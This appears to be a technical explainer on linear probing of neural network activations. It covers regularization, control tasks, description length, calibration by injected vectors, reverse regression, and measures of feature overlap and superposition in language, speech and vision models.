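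| Training examples | Isolated, mean difference | Isolated, discriminant | Overlapping, mean difference | Overlapping, discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | no inverse | 59% | no inverse |
| 5,000 | 97% | 78% | 59% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 93% | 59% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 97% | 59% | 80% |

Correcting for covariance only adds errors for the isolated feature but is essential for the overlapping one, where the corrected probe takes tens of thousands of examples to approach the predicted 81%. A regularized discriminant can do better than either probe with a few thousand examples, because a single large competing direction is easy to estimate even when the rest of Σ isn't.

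### What regularization costs

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with the same kind of penalty. They split the activations into principal directions, which are perpendicular directions whose variation is uncorrelated in the sample. The weight on each direction is then

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where v is the variance along that direction and c is the covariance between the activation's position along it and the feature.

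Without a penalty, the probe can give large weights to low-variance directions unrelated to the feature. In a finite sample, such a direction still has a small covariance with the feature. Dividing that covariance by the direction's tiny variance v gives a weight typically proportional to 1/√(vn), where n is the sample size. The penalty λ keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n.

But the penalty also shrinks the weight on a real feature in a low-variance direction. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations, using 8,000 prompts and λ = 10,000, so λ/n was 1.25. At that value, a direction with a variance of 10 keeps 89% of the weight it would have without the penalty, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 7%. A signal in the second direction therefore becomes about 12 times weaker relative to noise from the first.

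Small samples make this worse. With 800 examples and the same λ, the low-variance direction would keep less than 1% of its weight. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the sample doesn't vary in some directions, so a ridge probe gives those directions no weight. So a feature that accounts for little of the activation's variance can score badly when the training set is small or the penalty is heavy, even if it is almost perfectly readable in principle.

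Researchers usually choose the λ that gives the most accurate probe on held-out data. Shen and colleagues, for example, tried nine values from 0.001 to 100,000. Training error can't be used to choose λ because it is always lowest with no penalty. In the birth-year experiment, the probe without a penalty had a mean squared error of 0.067 on its training data, compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe. On this scale, always guessing the average gives an error of 1. If the activations were normally distributed, the error of the probe without a penalty would be about 0.28 on new people, more than four times its training error.

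### Controls

A high held-out score can have several explanations, and each control tests a different one. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and score it the same way. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) did this with a logistic probe and got an accuracy of 48.75% and an AUC of 0.48, both close to chance. A score well above chance would have suggested a fault in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training data. Shuffling can't reveal that a probe detects recipes instead of English, because it also breaks the link between recipes and labels.

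*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control for memorization by the probe. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag everywhere it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing words and memorizing the tag for each. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

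A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe is therefore much less able to memorize, though its 71.2% accuracy on random tags is still substantial.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4 points). They suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method would have ranked as the least selective, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't carry information about random tags.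 Activations usually do carry word identity, which determines a word's random tag.

Control tasks can test for confounds other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave every activation at a given position the same random label, to test how well a probe could do by recognizing positions. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels in their original order beat this second control by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

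Running the same probe on an untrained network tests whether training made the feature readable. Random weights still pass on a lot of information about the input. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the layers above them with random ones. Probes on the first of these random layers identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained layer and 91.3% for the word vectors alone. The random layer therefore provided most of the trained layer's gain over the word vectors.

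A baseline probe tests whether something simpler than the activation would be enough. It might receive only the word's identity, or only the activation's norm (its length). Rubin and colleagues needed a norm baseline because altering a sentence's activations in any direction might change the length of later activations. In untrained networks, a probe given only the norm stayed near chance in the main tests with strong alterations.

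Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can mislead when the activation and the baseline's input carry different information. Suppose word identity alone gives 90% accuracy on parts of speech, and the activation encodes part of speech only where word identity leaves it ambiguous. A probe on the activation might then be 60% accurate, 30 points below the baseline, even though the activation carries the information that the baseline lacks.

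*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together. If the combined probe in this example were 97% accurate, the method would credit the activation with 7 points. In a test on parts of speech in ELMo, with the uncontextualized word vectors as the baseline, the first layer added 0.22 bits of usable information per word and the second added 0.20. Simple subtraction had given 0.20 and 0.16, which exaggerated the decline between layers. Conditional probing accounts only for the baselines that researchers include.

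### How easily a probe learns the feature

Two probes can need very different numbers of training examples to reach the same accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that reducing the training data made part-of-speech probes more selective, meaning that the gap between their accuracy on real tags and on randomly assigned tags grew. This suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn. A learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy against the number of training examples, shows such differences.

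Description length turns the idea into a single number. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. Sending n labels with K equally likely values takes n log₂K bits. If the activations predict the labels, a probe can shorten the message.

In the online version of this code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, which takes −log₂p bits per label, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Before each new block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far. The total code is short if the probe predicts well early on, so its length is related to the area under the learning curve. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes this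 as a measure of how easy a feature is to extract, rather than whether a probe can extract it at all.

Voita and Titov found that description length revealed differences that accuracy did not. On ELMo's word vectors, probes with two hidden layers were more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. When they compared a trained layer with a random one, accuracies differed by only about 2 points, but sending the tags took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one.

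A learning curve can also help explain a mediocre score. A feature half as strong as the isolated one in the table has an accuracy limit of 84%, close to the overlapping feature's 81%. A mean-difference probe would read this weaker, isolated feature with about 80% accuracy after 10,000 examples. The same probe would stall at 59% on the overlapping feature, and a discriminant without regularization would need about 100,000 examples to reach 80%. Training both kinds of probe on increasing amounts of data can therefore distinguish a weak feature from a strong one that overlaps with something else.

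### Scoring rare features

AUC is the same whether the feature occurs in half of all inputs or in one of every thousand. Like accuracy on a balanced test set, it therefore doesn't show what share of the probe's detections are false alarms when the feature is rare.

At d′ = 4, the AUC is 99.8%. With the threshold halfway between the class means, the probe detects 97.7% of inputs with the feature and raises a false alarm on 2.3% of the others. If 1,000 of a million inputs have the feature, the probe gives about 977 correct alarms and 22,700 false ones. Its precision, the fraction of its alarms that are correct, is only about 4%.

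Raising the threshold improves precision but makes the probe miss more cases. The probe detects 84% of cases with a precision of 38% when the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the mean for inputs without the feature. At 4 standard deviations, it detects half of them with a precision of 94%. *LLM Self-Recognition* sets its threshold to meet a target false-positive rate, which suits a detector of a rare feature better than a threshold at the midpoint.

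These figures rely on the far tail of the normal distribution, where real outputs may differ most from it. Checking them takes many examples without the feature. Even if a probe gave no false positives on 10,000 such examples, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a probe that detects half the cases of a feature occurring once in 1,000 inputs could have a precision of about 62%. A report on a probe for a rare feature should therefore give the feature's frequency, the threshold, and the precision and detection rate at that threshold.

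### Calibrating a probe with an injected direction

Researchers don't know in advance how strongly a network encodes a natural feature, so they can't easily tell whether a low score reflects the network or the probe. They can test the probe by adding a signal of known size and measuring how well the probe detects it. The simplest version adds a fixed vector to half of a set of stored activations. If the noise has standard deviation σ in all 4,096 directions and the vector has length 4σ, a mean-difference probe trained on 1,000 examples should be about 92% accurate. A much lower score would suggest a fault in the procedure or noise that doesn't match the prediction's assumptions.

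The experiment by Rubin and colleagues is a more demanding calibration because it adds the signal early in the network and reads it later. They built it to study introspection, or a model's ability to report on its own internal activity. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published its weights from every stage of training. In each trial, they added the same vector to every word token of one of the nine sentences at layer 0. The vector's direction was either random or that of a concept such as "volcanoes", and its length was a set multiple of the median activation length at that layer. A logistic probe then read layer 24 at the end of the prompt to identify which of the nine sentences had received the vector, so chance accuracy was 11.1%.

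With a vector four times the median length, the probe was 37.2% accurate on the untrained network, 98.3% after 8.4 billion tokens of training, and 99.1% on the finished base model. The same probe with shuffled labels scored 11.3% on the untrained network, so the 37.2% reflected a real signal that random weights had carried from the altered sentence to the end of the prompt. When asked which sentence had been altered, the model was at chance after 8.4 billion tokens and 89.6% accurate by the end of training.

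Smaller injections show how sensitive the probe was. Accuracy with a vector of the median length rose from 18.3% before training to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens, with the layer to read chosen on separate data. A second experiment, which gives a fuller calibration curve, left out the instructions and the question, used only random directions at layer 6, and read layer 24 at unaltered tokens after the list.

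| Injection, in median activation lengths | Untrained, just after the list | Untrained, 256 tokens later | Trained, just after the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 13.5% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.1% | 53.0% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 21.5% | 48.1% |

In the untrained networks, an injection of size 1 is indistinguishable from none, and the signal first becomes detectable at size 2. In the trained network, doubling the injection from 4 to 8 lowers the score, so the same score can correspond to more than one injection size. The trained network's score without any injection is also higher than expected by chance. Rubin and colleagues could not explain this, and decided not to use the experiment to judge how training changes the way the signal spreads.

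The curve calibrates the probe and the network together, so a low score could mean either that the probe missed the signal or that little of it reached the later token. Injected vectors as long as a whole activation are far larger than the shifts many natural features cause. An injection of the same relative size may also disrupt one checkpoint more than another, so the rise in accuracy during training doesn't measure encoding strength alone.

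The calibration may not hold for other kinds of text either. With injections of size 8 in the untrained networks, the fitted probes were 21–29% accurate on new numbered lists, but only 11–12% when Rubin and colleagues removed the sentence labels. This also shortened the input and moved the altered words closer to the token the probe read.

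## Measuring how strongly a feature is encoded

The simplest measure of encoding strength is the length of δ, the shift between the two class means. Activations at different layers can differ greatly in length, so the length of δ is meaningful only relative to another quantity at the same layer, such as the within-class standard deviation or the median activation length.

The sampling errors that tilt a probe vector also make δ look longer than it is. In 4,096 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and noise of standard deviation σ in each direction, a true shift of 4σ would look like about 5.7σ, and a feature that the network doesn't represent would appear to shift the activation by about 4σ. To remove this bias, researchers can estimate δ on each half of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent and cancel on average, so the dot product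 estimates ‖δ‖².

### Predicting activations from features

Reverse regression predicts every entry of the activation from the feature, the opposite direction to a probe. The reverse R² is the fraction of the activation's variance that this regression explains on held-out inputs, and it estimates the feature's variance share.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the best prediction is the average activation of the matching class. The two predictions differ by δ, so for a feature that occurs in a fraction p of inputs, the earlier formula for a feature's variance gives

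variance share = p(1 − p)‖δ‖² / total variance

where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the activation's entries. The same shift takes a share about 250 times smaller when the feature occurs in one of every thousand inputs than when it occurs in half of them. The table shows the effect in 4,096 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction.

| Length of δ | Frequency | Variance share | d′ |
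|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 4σ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0004% | 4 |
| 64σ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 64 |

The features in the first and last rows have the same variance share, although one shifts the activation 16 times as far as the other. The features in the first two rows have the same shift and d′ and differ only in frequency. A report on encoding strength should therefore give the shift length, variance share and frequency separately.

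Researchers usually train probes on balanced data, and a variance share measured on such data applies only to that mixture of inputs. To estimate the share in ordinary text, they can keep the measured δ but use the feature's natural frequency and the total variance of activations on ordinary text.

Correlated features complicate this. In the earlier example, the "Christmas" and "December" vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, and December appears in 80% of texts that mention Christmas and 10% of those that don't. If half the texts mention Christmas, a reverse regression on Christmas alone explains a variance of 0.58. Christmas's own vector contributes only 0.25, and the rest comes from December. Removing Christmas from a regression on both features would reduce the explained variance by only 0.13, because December partly predicts Christmas.

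The variance that two correlated features share can't be attributed to either one alone, so these figures measure different things. The joint regression's coefficients are easier to interpret. With enough data and no other correlated features, they recover both representation vectors, including the correct length of 1 for Christmas.

### Why probe weights don't show where a feature is encoded

Finding the entries of the activation to which the probe gives large weights does not replace the reverse regression. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from several measurements, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement and with what sign. They were writing about brain recordings, but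 a filter corresponds to a probe vector and a pattern to a representation vector.

In one example, a classifier has two measurements. The first averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. The second averages 0 in both, so on its own it carries no information about the class. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first measurement and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

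The second measurement is useful only for cancelling noise, like the uninformative recording site in the earlier brain-imaging example. Adding twice the second measurement to the first reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and keeps the class means 3 apart, so accuracy rises from about 93% to 99%.

A variable that improves a prediction without being statistically related to the target is called a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for any case with one informative variable and one suppressor. The suppressor's weight divided by the informative variable's weight is

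−c s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between their noise, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative variable and the suppressor. In the example above, c is −0.77 and s₁/s₂ is 2.6, which gives 2. The less a suppressor varies, the larger the weight it needs to cancel a given amount of noise, so an entry that barely changes between inputs can have one of the largest weights in a probe.

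Wilming and colleagues show that setting an entry's weight to zero, or shuffling its values between inputs, still gives importance to the suppressor, because the classifier's error rises without it. These tests identify the entries the probe relies on, which can differ from where the network encodes the feature.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts a filter w into a pattern a:

a = Σₓw / Var(w·x)

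Here Σₓ is the covariance of the measurements x over all inputs. Unlike the within-class covariance Σ, it includes the variation between the classes. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one measurement and the probe's output, divided by the output's variance. The formula is equivalent to a regression that predicts the measurements from the probe's output.

If both classes in the example are equally common, the overall variances are 3.27 and 0.15 and the covariance is still −0.30. With the filter (1, 2), the first entry of Σₓw is 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67, and the second is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. Dividing by the output's variance, which is also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first measurement contains the signal.

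*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) points out that the conversion removes suppressors completely for a linear discriminant. Applied to the discriminant's weights, Σ⁻¹δ, the formula returns a multiple of δ, the difference between the class means, which a researcher who has the labels could compute directly. The paper extends the conversion to nonlinear models by fitting a linear approximation around one input and converting its weights using similar inputs.

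The conversion is more informative for probes that don't find the best direction, because it shows what their output follows. In the earlier case, where a strong feature overlapped with a large competitor (c = 0.9, τ = 10σ), the mean-difference probe was only 59% accurate. Converting its weights gives a pattern about 1 degree from the competitor's direction and 25 degrees from the feature's. The probe's output mostly follows the competitor, even though its probe vector is exactly δ. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as correct as the filter it comes from.

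A small weight can also be misleading, because the measurement may still be informative. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when two measurements are almost equally informative, the fitting procedure may use only one of them. They add that the weights also depend on the penalty used in training. The coefficients of a reverse regression can mislead in the same way when its features are correlated or it uses a penalty.

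### A speech model dominated by speaker identity

Shen and colleagues used reverse regression to measure how much of the variance in wav2vec2-base's activations the speaker and phone features each explain, which probe accuracy doesn't show. They measured this in three versions of the model: the original, one trained further to transcribe speech, and one they trained to identify speakers.

Shen and colleagues described each frame of audio with five sets of features: acoustic measurements (such as pitch), the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, the meaning of the current word, and its grammatical role. They used about 230,000 frames to fit a ridge regression that predicted the model's activation from all five sets. They then removed one or two sets at a time, refitted the regression, and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. A larger rise means that the removed features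 explained more variance that the remaining features couldn't.

In the original and transcription models, removing either the acoustic or the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. Speaker identity contributed less to the transcription model than to the original, and very little in its top layers. A linear probe could still identify speakers from those layers more accurately than always guessing the most common speaker.

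The speaker-trained model showed the reverse pattern. In layers 9 to 12, the full regression explained most of the variance in the activations. From about layer 7 upwards, removing the acoustic or phonetic features from the regression made almost no difference, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. Phone probes still beat their baseline in every layer, so phones were linearly readable to some extent even where they explained almost none of the variance.

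This could follow from the separation formula. The recordings come from about 250 speakers, so the speakers' average activations can differ along at most about 249 independent directions. An activation has 768 entries, which leaves over 500 perpendicular directions along which the averages don't differ. If activations also vary little along these directions for other reasons, a probe could read even a small phonetic shift along them. Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

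Removing a set of features also gives the regression fewer predictors, which could raise the unexplained variance by itself. As a control, Shen and colleagues kept every predictor but shuffled one set's values between frames. The results closely matched those from removing the set.

Overlap between the feature sets is also unlikely to explain the result for speakers. A classifier using the acoustic and phonetic features together identified the speaker only 7% of the time, so these features could replace little of the information in the speaker labels. Grammar and word meaning overlap more, since a word's meaning vector predicts its part of speech with 63% accuracy. But grammar still explained some variance that word meaning didn't. Removing the grammatical features from the regression while keeping the word vectors raised the unexplained variance in the original model, the transcription model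 and the text model BERT.

The size of a feature set affects its apparent contribution. The word-meaning set had 100 numbers per word, while the acoustic set had 25 per frame. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 numbers, the vectors' contribution to the original model fell to about 57% of its previous value, and with 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. Part of the gap between any two sets may therefore reflect how many numbers researchers used to describe each one. Comparing one feature set across several models is safer because the description stays the same.

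The result for the speaker-trained model may not generalize either. Shen and colleagues trained and analysed it on the same 100-hour collection of audiobooks, so it had already learned to separate the speakers in the analysis. Another speaker-identification model, trained on a different collection, looked much like the original wav2vec2-base. Shen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar recordings or a different training procedure could explain the difference. One feature can clearly account for most of a network's variance while others remain readable, but training for speaker identification doesn't always produce this result.

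### Why random networks allow linear readout

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) asked whether a successful probe shows that a network organizes its activations around the probed features. They call the strongest form of this organization a linear world model, in which a linear map from a chosen set of features accounts for most of the variance in the activations.

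A wide enough network can pass a linear probing test without any training. Suppose each entry of the activation is a randomly chosen nonlinear function of the input. A property such as an object's position is also a function of the input, and if it is smooth enough, it equals a weighted average over all possible random functions. The network's entries are a random sample of those functions, so a weighted sum of them approximates the full average. With d entries, the expected squared error of this readout is at most a constant divided by d. The constant is larger for more complicated properties, so this bound doesn't determine whether 768 entries are enough for any particular one.

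Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two hidden variables. They passed the variables through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small nonlinear network. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the two variables through a linear readout. Once the width reached about 100 entries, probes on the random networks had a forward R² (the R² of an ordinary probe) close to 1.

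At a width of 1,024, all the networks had a forward R² of about 1.00, so an ordinary probe would not distinguish them. But their reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, 0.78 for those trained without it, and about 0.2 for random networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raises reverse R² because reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty favours encoding the variables in high-variance directions.

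A low reverse R² can also reflect how many features the regression includes. A linear regression on r features can predict variation in the activation along at most r independent directions, so reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the r directions where the activation varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues call this limit the ceiling and recommend reporting both reverse R² and the fraction of the ceiling it reaches. For the networks trained without weight decay, the ceiling was 0.80, so the two variables explained nearly all the variance that any two could.

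Measuring a feature against its ceiling doesn't correct for how rare the feature is. The 4σ feature in the table above reaches about 80% of its ceiling when it occurs in half the inputs, but under 2% when it occurs in one of every thousand.

### Pretrained vision models

To study real models, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes, each containing four people and two animals, and used the figures' 12 position coordinates as the features. They compared six pretrained vision models with untrained copies of the same networks. The DINO models learned from unlabelled images, DeiT from images labelled by category, and CLIP from images paired with captions.

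| Model | Forward R², pretrained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², pretrained | Reverse R², untrained | Fraction of ceiling, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
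| CLIP, base | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Pretraining raised reverse R² proportionally far more than forward R², but the positions still explained at most about a quarter of the variance in any model. In the larger pretrained DINOv3 models, positions were easier to read (higher forward R²) but explained less of the variance (lower reverse R²). Positions also became easier to read from the untrained DINOv3 networks as activations widened from 384 to 1,024 entries, which the theorem on random features would suggest.

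Regularization can exaggerate the effect of pretraining on readout. With a fixed ridge penalty, the untrained base DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the R² to 0.66. The fixed penalty shrank the probe weights much more for untrained networks because their activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of their pretrained counterparts.

Reverse R² doesn't show whether the features occupy the activation's main directions of variation or many minor ones. Spectral concentration measures this as the average fraction of variance that the features predict in each of the r directions with the most variance, where r is the number of independent features and each direction counts equally. For the base DINOv3, it was 0.03 before pretraining and 0.26 after. The pretrained model's 17 leading directions held 90% of the variance that positions could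 predict, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59 directions to reach 90%.

But spectral concentration can be high without training. In the simulation, it reached 0.71 for random networks with 1,024 entries, even though their reverse R² was only about 0.2.

Kutluozen and colleagues also drew every scene in two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West. They trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, after subtracting each style's average activation. For the base DINOv3, using activations averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For an untrained copy, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. Pretraining improved the correlation by about 0.4 both within and across styles, which suggests that some of the learned directions encode position independently of drawing style.

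However, the transferred probes were badly calibrated, which correlation doesn't show because it ignores errors in scale. When Kutluozen and colleagues calculated R² across styles from the model's summary token, it was as low as −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average position. Rescaling the outputs using half of the new style's images raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. Pretraining improved CLIP's transfer very little. Its average correlation across styles was 0.34, compared with 0.31 for its untrained copy.

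The gap in reverse R² appeared not only on cartoons but also on celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, where pretrained DINOv3 and CLIP models reached 28–36% of their ceilings and untrained copies reached 7–11%.

But on dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, pretraining the base DINOv3 raised forward R² from 0.16 to 0.42 and lowered reverse R² from 0.61 to 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so a random network that stays close to its input can have a high reverse R² without having learned anything. On 3D Shapes, another simple image set, the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84. A high reverse R² should therefore be compared with an untrained baseline, just as a high probe score should.

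### Small shares and curved features

A feature that explains little of the variance can still affect the network's output. A later layer can multiply a weak signal by large weights, so a direction with 0.1% of the variance may affect the output more than one with 10%. The network described earlier, which computes an easy feature and a hard one, can't produce the correct answer without the hard feature, even though that feature explains little of the variance. Reverse regression, like probing, only measures associations, so it can't show whether a model uses a feature.

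Variance share can also be low because the activations follow a curve as the feature changes. Suppose an activation has two entries, the cosine and sine of an object's angle, and all angles are equally common. The angle completely determines the activation, but a linear reverse regression on the angle as a number from −180 to 180 explains only about 30% of the variance, because it fits a straight line to a circle. A regression on the angle's sine and cosine explains all of the variance.

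The way researchers code features can reverse a comparison between networks. Kutluozen and colleagues compared the pretrained base DINOv3 with untrained copies on 3D Shapes. When they coded hues by their sine and cosine and left out object shape, the pretrained network's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained average. When they coded every factor, including shape, as a position on a single scale, it was 0.08 higher. A low share is weak evidence that a network barely encodes a feature until researchers have tried other reasonable ways of coding it.

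## Measuring how distinct a feature is among thousands of others

Measuring a feature's distinctiveness takes a list of the other features' directions and a record of which features are active on each input.

### Overlap weighted by activity

With labelled data, the difference between class means gives one direction per feature. If some features tend to occur together, as Christmas and December do, a joint regression on all the labels separates their directions better. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and provides a decoder vector for each of its latents, often tens of thousands of them, along with each latent's value on every input. Labelled directions are useful when researchers already suspect a few competing features, while a sparse autoencoder can reveal others they hadn't thought of.

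Mean differences make two features' directions look more alike than they are if both are computed with the same negative examples. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and each shifts the activation by 4σ in 4,096 dimensions. Researchers estimate each shift from 500 examples with that feature and the same 500 examples with neither. The sampling error in the shared examples affects both estimates and gives them a cosine of about 0.25. Using separate negative examples for each feature removes this bias.

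The next step is to find which features vary together in the inputs that the probe will read. For a probe vector b, the variance of the interference is

∑ⱼ∑ₖ (b·aⱼ)(b·aₖ) Cov(zⱼ, zₖ)

where aⱼ and zⱼ are again the representation vector and value of feature j, and both sums cover every feature except the one the probe is meant to read. This is the co-activity-weighted overlap. Shi and colleagues weight overlaps by covariance in the same way to calculate the total error of a set of linear readouts. For a classifier, the covariances should come from one class at a time, because d′ depends on variation within each class.

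Researchers can measure the interference from other features without computing a covariance for each of the roughly 128 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,000 latents. For each input, they add up zⱼ(b·aⱼ) over the other features, then take the variance of that total across inputs. The result describes how much the directions overlap before any correction if b is the feature's own representation vector, or the interference that remains after the probe's correction if b is a trained probe vector.

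Researchers can also compare this figure with the measured within-class variance of the probe's output. If the measured variance is much larger, most of it comes from noise or from features missing from the list.

A common shortcut is to report the cosine between a feature's direction and the nearest other direction, but this can rank features in the wrong order. Suppose all directions have length 1, and each probe uses its feature's own direction. One feature has a neighbour at a cosine of 0.6, but the neighbour appears in only one of every thousand inputs, so the interference has a standard deviation of 0.02. Another feature's nearest neighbours are at a cosine of only 0.05, but there are 2,000 of them, and each appears independently in 5% of inputs. The standard deviation of its interference is 0.49, which limits d′ to about 2.

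The nearest cosine also doesn't reflect which features occur together. If those 2,000 features come in 100 groups of 20 that always appear together, and every cosine is positive, the interference within each group adds up, raising the standard deviation to 2.2 and lowering d′ to 0.46. If half the cosines in each group are negative, the interference cancels completely. The nearest cosine has a magnitude of 0.05 in all these cases.

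A competitor can interfere with a feature even when the two don't occur together. It can cause a false alarm when the feature is absent if their overlap is positive, while a negative overlap lowers the output and can make a classifier miss the feature only when both are present. This is why, as Shi and colleagues note, features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference, provided that the decoder ignores negative readings.

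### Probe vectors against representation vectors

For a set of probes, define a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ, the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries are the signal, and the other entries in each row are the possible sources of interference for that probe. A probe reads its feature well only if all the off-diagonal entries in its row are close to zero, at least for features that vary in the dataset.

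Comparing representation vectors with each other can give a different picture. In the earlier example, the cat and happy representation vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are only 45 degrees apart. But with the probe vectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy, the matrix is

| | Cat present | Happy present |
|---|---|---|
| Cat probe | 1 | 0 |
| Happy probe | 0 | 1 |

so neither feature interferes with the other's probe.

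The two comparisons differ much more in the construction by Garg and colleagues mentioned earlier, which adds one large vector to every representation vector and a different, nearly perpendicular one to every probe vector. If the original vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and both shared vectors have length 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probe vectors. A feature's own probe vector and representation vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet with enough dimensions, the matrix is still close to 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because the two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular.

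This arrangement requires long vectors, in this example about 3.2 times the length of the originals. Garg and colleagues prove that if no probe or representation vector is longer than γ, and every readout is accurate to within ε, the cosine between a feature's probe and representation vectors must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, these two vectors converge and different features become perpendicular.

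The cosine between a feature's two vectors is therefore worth reporting. If the noise is equal in every direction and the probe has no interference, d′ equals the ratio of the feature's strength to the noise, multiplied by this cosine. A cosine of 0.1 means that avoiding interference reduces the separation to a tenth of what it would be for an isolated feature of the same strength.

Researchers can build a similar matrix for a sparse autoencoder from its encoder and decoder vectors. Garg and colleagues mention some confusion over which of the two is a feature's "true" direction, but each has its own role. The encoder sets small or negative values to zero, so modest off-diagonal entries may not affect the latents.

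### Feature dimensionality

Researchers who know only the representation vectors can use the feature dimensionality from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / ∑ⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the representation vector of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself, which contributes ‖Wᵢ‖². The other terms add up to the total overlap that the toy-model paper also used, so D is the feature's squared length divided by the sum of its squared length and that overlap.

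- Two opposed vectors of length 1 have an overlap of 1, so each has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- Five vectors of length 1, spaced evenly in a plane, have an overlap of 1.5 each, which gives D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.
- If one vector of the opposed pair shrinks to half its length, it has D = 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The other has D = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.
- A vector of length 0.1 that is perpendicular to all the others has D = 0.01/0.01 = 1.

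Shi and colleagues report that the values of D can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Each opposed pair uses one dimension, and its values add up to 1. The five vectors in a plane use two dimensions, and their values add up to 2. D can therefore be read as a feature's share of a dimension.

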